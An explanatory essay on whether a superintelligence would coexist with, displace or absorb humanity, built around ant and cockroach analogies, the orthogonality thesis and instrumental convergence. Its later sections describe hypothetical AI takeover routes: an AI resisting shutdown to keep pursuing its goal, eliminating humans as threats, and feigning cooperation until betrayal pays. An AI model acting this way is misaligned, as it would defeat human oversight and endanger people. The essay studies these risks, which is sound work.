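# Would Superintelligence Make Human Life Obsolete? Coexistence, Displacement, Absorption and the Comparison with Ants and Cockroaches

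## The question, and two opposite lessons drawn from ants

Superintelligence usually means an AI system that would greatly exceed the best human performance in nearly every kind of thinking. People who study AI disagree about whether humans would live alongside such a system, die out, or merge with it into something larger. People in this debate often draw a comparison with ants and cockroaches, which are far less capable than humans. Humans have ploughed up and paved over ant nests, accidentally shipped ants to new continents, and put out poison in their kitchens for generations. Ants and cockroaches have both survived, but humans have changed how they live, and some cockroaches now live almost entirely in human buildings.

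It is not obvious what humans should conclude from that. Some people infer that a weaker creature can survive a much stronger one, so humans would probably survive a superintelligence. Others point out that builders kill the ants living on their sites, and infer that a superintelligence could do the same to humans.

### What the words mean

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard definition of superintelligence, an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in Rafizadeh's *What if superintelligence were to make the world a better place?*). Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who popularised the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), gives a looser definition in Info-Tech Research Group's interview *Godfather of AGI on Why Big Tech Innovation Is Over*. He says an AGI can generalise beyond what it has learned roughly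 as well as a person can, and a superintelligence can do so far better than any person.

Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, uses the word more broadly. He told a Harvard audience that superintelligence has been around for thousands of years in the form of corporations, democracies, religions and cultures, because all of these can do things no human can do alone (Harvard Gazette, *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, 2025). If Weyl is right, people already live inside superintelligences, and it makes little sense to ask how one would treat them from outside. The ant comparison only works with Bostrom's sense of the word, in which a superintelligence is separate from humans.

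"Obsolete" is more easily misunderstood, because "nobody needs them" can be confused with "they are gone". A being is obsolete when nobody needs it any longer for the functions it used to perform. A cart horse put out to pasture after the farm buys a tractor is obsolete, but it is alive and may be having the best years of its life. A broiler chicken is highly useful to people, yet it spends its few weeks of life in a crowded shed before slaughter. You cannot tell from a creature's usefulness how well it lives, or even whether it lives.

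The same goes for people. Goertzel expects AI to take over most jobs. He thinks people in the United States who no longer make money for any corporation would vote themselves a basic income, but he doubts that anyone would pay for one in sub-Saharan Africa, where he has run an AI office. Workers in both places would be equally obsolete, but they would live very different lives.

Obsolescence can also extend beyond paid work to human judgment. In *The bittersweet desire for intelligence*, Kim worries that if machines discover physics that no human could follow, people might end up like pets, receiving conclusions without reasons. A dog given a veterinarian's prescription gets no explanation, though it is usually fine.

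The first of the three outcomes, *coexistence*, means that humans survive as a separate species beside a superintelligence, as ants do beside humans. This could be good or bad for humans. Witkowski's 2018 essay *Symbiotic AI* uses "symbiosis" in the biologist's broad sense, for any close interaction between organisms that share a medium, and gives three examples. A clownfish and a sea anemone protect each other, a remora eats a shark's scraps without harming the shark, and a deer tick drinks its host's blood. Witkowski thinks that humans and an autonomous AI could end up in any of these arrangements, including one where the AI is the parasite and humans eventually die off.

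At that point coexistence has turned into *displacement*, in which humans lose most of their numbers and territory, or even die out, because a superintelligence uses what they depend on. A few thousand survivors on a reserve would still count as displacement.

*Absorption* is the outcome in which humans and AI become so interdependent that they function as parts of one larger whole. Witkowski's model for this is the mitochondrion, the part of a complex cell that supplies most of its energy. Around two billion years ago one cell took in another, neither killed the other, and their descendants have lived as a single cell ever since. Mitochondria have survived and in one sense done very well, but they can no longer live outside the cell.

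### The flooded anthill

The best-known version of the warning comes from the physicist Stephen Hawking. UPI (2015) reported it on 8 October 2015, when Hawking's answers to questions from Reddit users came out, and *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reproduced the exchange. A teacher of AI had written in about what the teacher called "The Terminator Conversation", in which students assume that dangerous AI means evil AI. Hawking agreed that this was the wrong picture. He wrote that the real risk "isn't malice but competence": a system that is extremely good at achieving goals that differ from ours. He compared it to a person running a hydroelectric project who has no hatred of ants but floods an anthill because it lies in the valley the reservoir will fill.

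Hawking reused the passage almost word for word in his last writings, which were published after his death. The World Economic Forum's *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* (2018) excerpts those writings.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for two decades that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, uses an analogy like Hawking's, with a skyscraper in place of the dam. He told the journalist Ezra Klein in October 2025 that people who build a skyscraper over an ant heap are "not trying to kill the ants"; they only want the building. Cal Newport quotes the line in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* and objects that Yudkowsky spends the interview on what superintelligent machines would do and never explains how anyone will build them.

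That is a fair complaint about a forecast, but it doesn't answer the conditional question of what would happen if superintelligence were built. Newport's reasons for calm have also quickly become dated. He wrote that the best coding models struggled to get much beyond basic demos. In February 2026, *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* (Smith, 2026) relayed a remark by Spotify's co-chief executive that the company's best developers no longer write code. Rafizadeh reports that later that year, thousands of OpenAI's agents working together produced a formal proof on the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. None of this amounts to superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, which requires superiority in nearly every domain, but it makes the conditional question seem more worth asking.

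Other writers use much the same image. Vakanski, summarising Bostrom's book, describes a superintelligence that neither hates nor loves humans and wipes them out as a builder wipes out an ant colony on a building site. Gregory Stock, a biophysicist who does not expect doom, asks in *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!* how much anyone worries about a hornet nest they destroy, a question he takes from his 2026 book. These comparisons are meant to show that AI could hurt us without hating us, and they do so well, because most of the harm humans do to insects involves no hatred.

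### The ants that are still here

The reassurance has no author as famous as Hawking, and it tends to appear in blog posts, talks and comment threads. An early datable example is an August 2016 post by Feld, a venture capitalist who begins by saying he is very optimistic about superintelligence. He compares how superintelligence would relate to humans with how humans relate to ants, then lists what humans do with ants. They keep them in ant farms, ride bicycles over their hills, call the exterminator when a line of them crosses the kitchen, and live peacefully with them on forty acres. Both Hawking's lesson and its opposite can be drawn from this list. Feld doesn't choose between them, and he asks readers to tell him why the metaphor works.

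A participant in *Help me to understand AI alignment*, a thread on a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, writes that humans haven't killed all the ants, or even tried to. Humans kill ants, the participant says, only when the ants get in the way.

In a talk summarised in Mindstone's *The Evolutionary Case for Why Humans Will Prevail Over AI*, the data scientist Akshaya Kadidal draws a different lesson from cockroaches, which people have tried and failed to exterminate for centuries despite an enormous advantage in intelligence. A reader of the magazine The Argument makes the same point about *Anopheles gambiae*, the mosquito that carries malaria. Yudkowsky often talks about horses, whose numbers humans mostly control. The reader replies that humans would be better off without this mosquito, strongly dislike it, and are nowhere close to getting rid of it.

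These two reassurances rest on different assumptions. Ants survive because hardly anyone wants them all dead, whereas cockroaches survive even though plenty of people would like to wipe them out. Taking comfort from ants therefore means assuming that a superintelligence wouldn't want to eliminate humans, while taking comfort from cockroaches means assuming that it couldn't. The second assumption is stranger, because a superintelligence is by definition better than humans at nearly everything.

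Goertzel finds another reason for hope in how humans treat squirrels. He says humans are in charge of the squirrels in Yellowstone Park but don't tell them whom to mate with or which tree to climb. If there were a plague, people might bring them medicine. He hopes that a beneficial superintelligence would treat people the same way, staying in the background but stepping in to stop a war. Survival in this comparison depends on goodwill, which humans don't show the ants or cockroaches in the other comparisons.

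Those who give the warning are familiar with the reassurance. *Its Favorite Things*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists "Why wouldn't AI just leave us alone?" among the questions that the book answers. A forum post called *But why would the AI kill us* discusses a similar question, whether an AI that didn't care about humans might let them live because it had no particular reason to kill them. The post and the reassurance from ants both assume that the AI is indifferent to humans, so the two sides can agree on that point. They disagree about whether an AI's indifference would be enough to get humans killed.

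### How an argument from analogy works

An argument from analogy starts from a case that people know and draws a conclusion about one that they don't. Written out in full, the argument from ants has five steps:

1. Humans stand in certain relations to ants. They are much more able, for instance, and they want some of the same land.
2. Something happened to the ants.
3. It happened because of those relations.
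4. A superintelligence would stand in the same relations to humans.
5. So something similar would probably happen to humans.

People usually leave out step 3, though much of the argument depends on it. If ants have survived because they are small and breed quickly, their survival is very little evidence about what would happen to humans, who are large and breed slowly. The comparison is more informative if ants have survived because people seldom have a reason to target them, provided that a superintelligence would also seldom have a reason to target humans.

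An analogy breaks when the two cases differ in something that step 3 relied on. A biologist who questioned Hawking challenged his anthill analogy this way, arguing that living species grab resources because billions of years of selection favoured those that reproduced the most, and that nobody needs to build an AI like that. Rafizadeh makes a similar point, that humans evolved under scarcity and competition and a machine need not inherit the resulting drives. Hawking accepted the difference but offered another explanation. Citing the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, he answered that a very intelligent system would probably seek to survive and gather resources whatever its goal, because both help with almost any goal, and that humans could lose their resources in the process. The analogy then requires only that the dam's builder have a project, not an animal's drives. Whether or not Omohundro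 is right, the exchange shows how to test an analogy by finding a difference, asking whether it matters, and checking whether the argument still works without the assumption that failed.

Both sides also tend to overlook a difference in scale. Hawking's example concerns one colony in one valley, while the reassuring argument concerns all the ants in the world. Both stories are true, since the reservoir drowns the colony and ants in general survive. When Hawking asks us not to put humanity in the position of those ants, he treats the whole human species as the single colony. That is right if the superintelligence's project would cover the Earth and wrong if it would cover only a valley, but the comparison with ants can't settle how large the project would be.

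The two sides also need the comparison to show different things. Hawking uses the anthill only to show that a capable agent *can* destroy a weaker one without meaning it any harm, and one example is enough for that. Anyone who argues that humans would survive because ants did is making a claim about what *usually* happens, so it matters a great deal which animals are in the sample. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, picked dogs, imagining a time when humans would be "to robots what dogs are to humans". TechRadar's *Quote of the day by tech pioneer Claude Shannon* calls this a warning in its headline but treats it in the text as a picture of companionship and mutual love. Noah Smith's essay opens with a pet rabbit that bit his finger by accident. He observes that he would be dead if it had been a tiger, and that people generally keep pets weaker than themselves for that reason.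 Humans have never before had to apply that rule to intelligence.

Choosing an animal mostly comes down to choosing which relations to carry across. The debate keeps returning to five of them:

- The gap in ability may be wider than the one between people and ants, since Hawking spoke of machines that exceed us by more than we exceed snails, and Goertzel, in Shapira, in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, recalls an early mailing list whose members readily pictured humans as amoebas beside a superintelligence.
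- Shared resources matter because the anthill is in danger only if the builder wants the valley, so one has to ask whether a superintelligence would want the land, energy and materials that people live on.
- Usefulness might protect humans as pollination gives people a reason to protect bees, an example from *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, or it might not, which is the issue behind the saying "we don't trade with ants" that AI Impacts disputes.
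- Communication is something that people and ants lack, while people and AI systems already talk to each other in human languages.
- Who made whom differs as well, because ants had no hand in designing the human brain and humans are building the AI, a contrast that Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, turns into a thought experiment.

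## The case that humans would live on alongside superintelligence

People who expect coexistence offer several reasons for the ants' survival that might also hold between humans and a superintelligence. Together these reasons make an argument with four premises:

1. *Other aims.* A superintelligence would mostly want things that have nothing to do with humans. This is false if somebody builds one whose goals concern people, or if it comes to see people as a threat.
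2. *Other resources.* It would get most of its energy, materials and space from places that people don't depend on. This is false if it wants the same electricity, land or sunlight.
3. *More trouble than it is worth.* Where the two sides did collide, working around humans would cost it less than removing them. This is false if removal is easy, or if leaving people in place means giving up something valuable.
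4. *Survivable side effects.* Whatever it did to the planet for its own reasons would leave air, water and temperatures that humans can live with. This is false if machines are comfortable in conditions that kill people.

If all four hold, a superintelligence would mostly leave humans alone while changing the world around them. Some people would still die, as ants do under bicycle wheels. Feld describes the arrangement from the ant's side, as life in the shadow of giant forces that it can't picture or communicate with and that occasionally change its world.

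The second and third premises can partly substitute for each other, because a creature that never gets in the way is safe even if it would be easy to kill. The fourth is needed in every case, yet people seldom state it, perhaps because it holds almost automatically for ants. Humans also need breathable air and living soil, so they have their own reasons to keep the planet fit for ants.

### Other aims

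Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist known for his work on neural networks, makes the point most clearly that humans haven't wiped out ants. In *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a BCG interview, he says that being smarter than ants doesn't lead people to kill them. He adds that all the ants on Earth weigh about as much as all the humans and are far more numerous. He probably overestimates the ants' weight, but nobody disputes that they outnumber humans.

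He argues that most beings are interested in others like themselves because those are the ones they can work or compete with. Politicians, for example, pay attention to other politicians, and frogs to other frogs. Superintelligent AIs would therefore be interested mainly in other superintelligent AIs, and would give humans about as much thought as humans give ants.

That first premise is plausible, but a lack of interest doesn't protect anyone by itself. Few people have anything against frogs, yet about two in five amphibian species are at risk of extinction, largely because people have taken or altered their habitats. Schmidhuber has also made predictions that are hard to reconcile with the premise. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he quotes his own paper, which predicts that once somebody publishes a recipe for self-improving AI, many users will give their systems many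 different goals, often partly in conflict with human ones. He expects physics and the supply of resources to determine which goals prevail. Even if most superintelligences in such a world ignored humans, a single one that didn't could endanger them.

Goertzel, who hopes that a superintelligence would treat people as park rangers treat squirrels, has a different argument for the first premise. During Goertzel's debate with Shapira, the host suggested that humans and AIs share one game board, so that one side's success can mean the other's failure. Goertzel called this a childish way to look at the universe. He thinks that people who expect a superintelligence to accumulate resources are projecting passing human motives onto a very different kind of system. He said he could beat his five-year-old daughter and her friends at every game in the playground, but that this hardly sums up what he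 has achieved in life.

This argument works well against the assumption that an able being must want to win, but less well against Omohundro's argument that resources help with almost any goal. A superintelligence with no interest in competing with humans may still want the resources they need to live.

Goertzel's optimism depends on somebody building the right system first, because he doesn't think goodwill comes automatically with intelligence. He says he has a reasonably rigorous mathematical argument that a compassionate AGI with the right design would probably stay compassionate as it rewrote its own code. He has also tried to convince himself that an AGI that started out nasty would become kind, but has so far failed.

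Some people who expect coexistence draw on the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach, whom they credit with the idea of superintelligence as ambient, spread out over space and time. Bach himself was less reassuring in a Big Think interview, where he said that whether AI would squash people like bugs because it didn't need them could equally be asked about big corporations. Corporations already have goals that differ from those of the people who work for them, they usually last longer than people do, and an individual can do very little against one. But for now they rely on humans to make their decisions, which gives them a reason to keep people around that a superintelligence might lack. Bach thinks it will be very hard to build AI systems that treat people nicely.

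Bach is blunter in the abstract of a later talk, *Agency in an Age of Machines*. He describes AI as the first agent on Earth that is not part of the biosphere, and warns that it might compete with life itself instead of for a niche among living things. If he is right, the second premise is false.

### Other resources

Schmidhuber's main reason for accepting the second premise is that nearly all the resources a machine could use are beyond Earth. In a speech reported in TelecomTV's *Moonshot*, he pointed out that Earth receives less than a billionth of the sun's light. In *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*, Schmidhuber (2024) told an audience in Spain that AIs which set their own goals would go to space, where almost all the matter and energy is, and build robot factories that copy themselves. He expects them to spread through the solar system and then the galaxy.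 Axios' *Computers to be smarter than man by 2050, says AI expert* (2017) quotes him as saying they would colonise the Milky Way within a couple of million years.

Superintelligent machines might use Earth's resources even if far more are available in space, because Earth's are closer. Machines that begin on Earth would have to build their first factories, power stations and launch sites here. Earth receives only a tiny share of the Sun's light, which suggests that a superintelligence would give up little by sparing the planet, but it would still need a reason to give up even that.

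Stock makes the stronger claim that machines and humans are suited to different habitats. People live in what he calls the thin, wet film at the Earth's surface, and they use little energy by the standards of an advanced civilisation. He says AI does best in a cold vacuum and avoids water, so it would prefer space and have no reason to fight over a planet that appeals only to us. He allows that Earth has two attractions for AI, humans and the materials they extract for it.

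A vacuum insulates, so computers are hard to cool in space. They can lose heat only by radiating it away, and at room temperature a panel radiates at most about 460 watts per square metre from each side. A very large data centre might draw a gigawatt, which would require roughly a square kilometre of panels. Earth also has water, which many data centres use for cooling and chip factories use in large quantities. Space does offer constant sunlight and unlimited room, and future machines may be very different from today's. But Stock's argument would fail if Earth remained the easier place to build for even a century or two, because the machines could do a lot of damage to the wet film in that time.

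Another defence of the second premise, made by some readers in online arguments about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, is that competition is fiercest between near equals and fades as one side pulls ahead. A machine about as able as a person would probably want what people want, such as electricity from existing power stations. A vastly more able machine could find energy sources that nobody has thought of, and it would be odd for it to pull down people's houses to use the bricks. Humans collect solar power, and ants are hardly worse off for it. Leaving a thing as it is also usually takes less effort than remaking it. These readers accept that a superintelligence would sometimes harm people and that things could go badly wrong, but they think the result is more likely to be weird than fatal to everyone.

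Other readers doubt that the new sources of energy exist. They point out that humans used more energy as they became more powerful, moving from wood to oil to nuclear power, and that oil has done more damage than firewood did. They say that a being with vastly more power and no need for anything humans use sounds like a god, and that such gods appear only in fiction.

The critics also think that ants are much easier to live beside than people. An ant colony needs a patch of forest or garden. Eight billion humans need fertiliser, fuel and transport, and if machines took the oil fields and left people only firewood, modern farming would collapse. One critic guesses that nine in ten people would starve, and it is hard to see how anything like the present population could live without concentrated energy. The fourth premise is also doubtful, because machines might tolerate thinner oxygen or toxic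 rain. If they surrounded the sun with solar collectors (a "Dyson sphere"), Earth would freeze unless they left a gap for sunlight to reach it.

Another reply is that anthills are safe mainly because humans can't do much with them yet. They contain carbon and silicon, which a more advanced economy might want for computers. The critic who makes this point imagines an economy that starts at today's world output and grows by 33 percent a year. In about 350 years it would produce a dollar a year for every atom in the solar system, and someone would have found a use for anthills long before then. Nobody knows whether such growth is possible. The defenders answer that better technology might also let a wise being pick out exactly what it needs, so it would have no reason to touch every atom.

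The critics have the stronger case, because a wide gap in ability doesn't stop two sides from competing for the same resources. Humans were far cleverer than bison and still wanted the same grassland. A wide gap helps the weaker side only if the stronger side moves on to other resources, and the argument for coexistence doesn't show that it would.

Even if competition fades, people would first have to survive the stage at which humans and machines were roughly equal. One defender says people would still be powerful enough to negotiate at that point. Goertzel thinks the period between human-level AI and superintelligence is the most dangerous one, mostly because governments and other groups would try to use the new systems for their own ends. He expects it to last only months, which would leave little time to negotiate.

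### The trouble of getting rid of people

The forum essay that gave the example of bees and pollination argues that extermination would be unlikely even if humans and a superintelligence wanted some of the same things. It draws on evolutionary biology and game theory, and finds that powerful agents with conflicting goals usually settle into one of three arrangements.

In *mutualism*, both sides gain. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves wander among their young, which the wolves could easily eat. Zoologists think the wolves keep other predators away, while the monkeys help the wolves find rodents. In *conflict avoidance*, each side is better off keeping its distance. People and jellyfish sometimes hurt each other, but a diver who sees jellyfish usually swims somewhere else. In *indifference*, the stronger side barely notices the weaker one, as with humans and plankton.

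The essay claims that these arrangements are far more common than extermination, and that greater ability wouldn't change the proportions. Any technology that makes it easier to destroy a rival might also make it easier to avoid or cooperate with one. For example, if humans leapt ahead by a few centuries, they might kill whole schools of jellyfish with electromagnetic energy, but they would have little reason to if the same technology let each diver deal with the few nearby.

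The first claim depends heavily on which cases one counts. Including the many sea species that humans never meet adds many peaceful cases, but these tell us little about a species that lives where the stronger party wants to build. The essay concedes that human indifference has been terrible for many rainforest plants and animals, and that if an AI were indifferent to us, the outcome would depend entirely on its goals. An AI whose only goal was to master Go might never disturb anyone, but one whose goal was to turn the Earth into a perfect sphere could end human civilisation.

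The second claim leaves out what is given up by avoiding something. A diver loses almost nothing by swimming around a jellyfish, but a developer who builds around a wetland loses the use of that land. That loss grows as the developer finds more profitable uses for the land. Greater ability could therefore make it easier for a superintelligence to remove people, while also increasing what it gives up by leaving them where they are.

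The essay's other reason for expecting avoidance is that weak groups fight back. Desperate people can do far more damage than their numbers suggest, and destroying them tends to get harder as fewer remain. This might well deter a machine only somewhat more capable than humans. But ants can't threaten anyone this way, and humans might not be able to threaten a real superintelligence either. The threat of retaliation would protect humans most early on, when competition for resources was also likely to be fiercest, and less as the machines became more capable.

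Stock rejects the third premise. He thinks an AI could easily get rid of humanity by spending a century helping people hand over their transport, power, factories and food supply to it, and then switching itself off. He imagines 95 percent of the population dead within months, after which the AI could restart and hunt down the survivors. He is optimistic because he thinks AI would have no reason to do this. In his view, it lives in a different realm, and humans make good servants.

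His sketch also suggests a danger that ants don't face, since ant colonies don't rely on humans for water or electricity. If people came to rely on machines for both, and the machines then left for space as Stock and Schmidhuber expect, their departure alone could do much of the harm that Stock imagines them doing deliberately.

### A planet that machines might need too

James Lovelock, the British scientist who proposed the Gaia hypothesis, argued in his 2019 book *Novacene* that intelligent machines would have a selfish reason to keep the Earth alive. Gaia is his name for the Earth as a single system, in which living things and their surroundings together keep conditions suitable for life. In *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs*, an article adapted from the book, Lovelock (2020) predicts electronic beings that will design and build themselves out of today's AI. He calls them cyborgs,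 although they contain no flesh, and expects them to become thousands and then millions of times more intelligent than people.

By Lovelock's figures, the sun has grown 20 percent brighter over the past 3.5 billion years, which should have heated the Earth's surface to 50°C and set off a runaway greenhouse effect. He credited life with preventing this by removing carbon dioxide from the air and cooling the surface in other ways. The NZ Herald relays his example of a conifer that stays cooler than a nearby slate roof on a hot day because it evaporates water. Cyborgs would need a cool planet too, and Lovelock thought silicon life couldn't maintain one alone, so they would look after organic life for their own sake.

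In 1983 Lovelock and the atmospheric scientist Andrew Watson built Daisyworld, a computer model to show how life could regulate a planet's temperature without foresight. Meehan Crist explains it in *Our Cyborg Progeny*, a review of *Novacene* in the London Review of Books. Black daisies absorb heat and do well while the planet is cool. As its sun brightens, white daisies, which reflect heat, flourish and hold the temperature down. Watson later distanced himself from the idea that any planet with life will regulate its climate. He suggested that complex life might never have evolved on Earth if the climate had been less stable.

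Lovelock gives a reason to believe the fourth premise, which the other arguments mostly don't. If machines needed roughly the same temperatures as people, they wouldn't let the planet overheat. But his argument contradicts Stock's, so they can't both be grounds for reassurance. Stock's argument assumes that machines would prefer a cold vacuum to our habitat, in which case they wouldn't need a cool Earth.

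There may also be other ways to keep a planet cool. Schmidhuber's 2024 talk describes a project that uses AI to find better catalysts for pulling carbon dioxide out of the air, one of the tasks Lovelock attributed to living things. By Lovelock's figures, the sun brightens by less than one percent in a hundred million years, so a superintelligence would have plenty of time to work on a substitute for living things.

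Even if the machines did need organic life, they might not need people. Crist objects that it isn't clear that humans help Gaia control the climate, and wonders whether the cyborgs would keep us around out of nostalgia. Forests and plankton do far more than humans to cool the planet. In *James Lovelock*, a Science Focus interview, Lovelock says that humans contribute more through their intelligence than their metabolism, but beings a million times more intelligent than we are would seem to have little need for ours.

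Lovelock wrote only that the cyborgs would need us "initially at least", and he hoped that humans could enjoy a peaceful retirement during the first stage of the change. He thought that cyborgs would probably see people much as people see plants, and that their scientists might exhibit live humans as Kew Gardens exhibits plants.

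## The case that humans would be displaced

People who expect displacement often agree with Schmidhuber that a superintelligence would take little interest in humans, but they think its indifference would kill us. The best-known version of the case is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page of the book's online supplement, they say the most likely result of rushing to build smarter-than-human AI is that it would use up the Earth's resources pursuing some goal of its own and wipe out humanity along the way.

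The book's title overstates their certainty. They compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a brilliant doctor might conceivably save the friend. Their forecast is also conditional. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, another page of the supplement, they write that humanity should build superintelligence someday, after learning far more about how to do so.

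An AI might spare humans because it cared about them or because it had a use for them. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they think an AI is unlikely to care about us even a little, and that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. They also have to explain why an AI would take what humans need to live. The usual explanation combines two older ideas, the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence.

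### High intelligence with almost any goal

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom argued against relying on the common hope that a mind far wiser than ours would see that it ought to treat us well. His *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. He pictures intelligence and goals as perpendicular axes of a graph, so knowing how intelligent an agent is doesn't tell you what it wants. He defines intelligence as skill at predicting, planning and choosing means to an end, and an agent could devote any amount of that skill to counting the grains of sand on a beach.

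The thesis draws some support from David Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. Learning that a bridge is about to collapse makes you run only if you would rather not fall. If Hume was right, a superintelligence could know every fact about human suffering and do nothing, because those facts were irrelevant to anything it wanted.

Bostrom doesn't rely only on Hume. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about pain in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. That may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner. Similarly, even if there are moral truths that would move any fully rational being, a machine could plan superbly while lacking whatever faculty responds to them.

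Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes one way the thesis could be false. In this scenario, an agent could keep wanting paperclips for their own sake only if it was too unreflective to notice how pointless they are. A superintelligence that somebody paid to make paperclips would not have this limitation, so it could pursue them far more cleverly. A critic would have to show that wanting something pointless makes a planner worse at getting it, and it is hard to see why it would.

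The orthogonality thesis shows only that intelligence by itself doesn't guarantee that a machine will be kind, but people sometimes treat it as a forecast. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that they defend the modest claim that a clever mind could have terrible goals, then reason as if intelligence and goals had almost no relationship and hostile AI were therefore very likely. This criticism is fair, because companies train AI systems largely on human writing and try to make them helpful, rather than picking goals at random from all possible minds. Bostrom does say that a superintelligence that cares only about the digits of pi is "probably technically easier" to build than one that values human welfare, but that is a separate claim about engineering.

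### Why different goals lead to the same needs

Even a machine with a harmless-sounding goal, such as counting sand, could be dangerous. Omohundro, whose argument Hawking relied on, explained why in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), using a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. If somebody switches the robot off, it plays no more chess, so a robot that can think about its own future will try to stop them. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro says his nine-year-old nephew has no trouble with this reasoning, though some adults in his audiences have stood up, red in the face, to object. In a Memphis lecture transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he said the robot would also try to copy itself onto other machines and gather space, time, energy and matter for its chess, without particularly caring whom it hurt.

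Omohundro calls these tendencies drives, and expects them in any sufficiently advanced system unless its designers counteract them. Bostrom finds the word misleading. He points out that people with very different aims fill in tax returns because failing to would get in the way of those aims, not because they have a drive to do it. In his own version, the *instrumental convergence thesis*, some intermediate goals are useful for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His examples are self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

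Even an agent with a modest goal might keep using resources after achieving it. Bostrom imagines a machine whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to check the count again and again. Each check would be worth less than the one before, but the machine would keep going if it could get resources without giving anything up and had no better use for them. Bostrom adds that his reasoning is less secure where agents lack easy ways of gathering resources, or where several superintelligences have to take one another into account.

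Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) give a mathematical version of the argument in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. They divide the universe into regions and score the final state of each one for an agent, which picks the plan with the highest total score. The agent is indifferent to the region where humans live, so nothing that happens there changes its score. Suppose the agent could score higher in the other regions by using resources from the human region than it could without them, and that collecting them uses up nothing it needs elsewhere. Every optimal plan then interferes with the human region.

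A little concern for humans doesn't necessarily change this. If the agent does care about their region, let Δ be the most that events there could change its score. The result still holds whenever *U* is greater than *u* + Δ. The agent leaves humans alone only if it cares about them more than about what it could do elsewhere with their resources.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy universe in which each region is a row of cells containing 0s and 1s. The agent can destroy a cell by burning it, which yields one unit of energy, or use one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If it is indifferent to the human region and there are enough 0s elsewhere to turn into 1s, it burns every human cell, or all but one. If it does care about the human region, it turns the cells there into 1s or burns them, leaving at most one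 0. In either case, humans who valued a particular mixture of 0s and 1s would lose it.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to answer people who, like Schmidhuber, point to the far greater resources of space. An agent could use both space and the Earth, so anyone defending coexistence has to show that stripping the Earth would take more resources than it yielded. They doubt that it would, citing estimates that each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds about 100 million joules in living matter. By those figures, burning the biosphere would yield only as much energy as ten days of sunlight, so the lasting gain would be the ground itself.

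The proof is valid, but it does not show how closely a real AI would resemble the agent it describes. Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that literally maximising a score would require near-omniscience. They argue that a powerful system that only approximately maximised its score would probably still strip the same regions of resources if it could work out how.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for catastrophe needs a strong version of instrumental convergence, and that neither the leading informal argument nor the mathematical theorems about power-seeking establish it. An AI might find power useful without seeking it by dangerous means. More money would help people do almost anything they want, yet few rob banks, because robbery is difficult and robbers often go to prison.

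The doubts about instrumental convergence may be less reassuring about the superintelligent systems that worry Yudkowsky and Soares than about AI systems of roughly human ability. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the idea that agents with many different goals would seek power. He thinks it may have limited use for prediction, since one often can't rank an agent's options by how much power they bring without knowing what the agent wants. But he finds it more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, and a superintelligence might have that chance because nobody could stop it.

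### Three routes to human death

An AI that wanted more energy, matter and security could kill people in several ways, and the comparison with ants fits some of them better than others.

Humans could die as a side effect of large projects that had nothing to do with them. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". One of his examples is an AI that is told to cure cancer and covers the land with robotic laboratories, at the expense of the biosphere. Hawking's flooded anthill illustrates this danger well but may understate it, since dam builders need the same air as ants and machines may not. But side effects are often avoidable, and an AI that cared even slightly about people might be willing to build elsewhere to spare them.

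A superintelligence could also *take the land and energy that people live on*. It might want to put solar panels on a plain where people grow wheat. Moving the project would mean giving up that land, so a slight concern for people would protect them less. Bostrom goes further: "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources." But all human bodies together make up less than a ten-trillionth of the Earth's mass, so their material would be a poor reason to kill anyone, and much less valuable than the land and power stations.

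The comparison with ants is weaker because people need much more than ants do to survive. Machines could most easily start building where roads and electricity already exist, which is also where people live.

Finally, a superintelligence might want to *remove a threat*. Bostrom writes that even an agent interested only in the digits of pi would often have reason to eliminate threats to itself or its goals. Humans can switch machines off and retrain them. They could also build a second superintelligence with different goals, which might compete with the first for everything it wanted. The comparison with ants leaves out this motive, because ants can't build a rival to humanity.

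The forum essay that compared humans with jellyfish treated people's ability to fight back as a reason for an AI to avoid conflict, but that ability could also give the AI a reason to strike first. This motive would be strongest early on, while people still controlled weapons and chip factories. Good behaviour before a strike would prove little about what the AI would do later. As Bostrom observes, an AI that cooperated with humans because this got it more digits of pi would turn on them once it expected to get more digits by destroying them.

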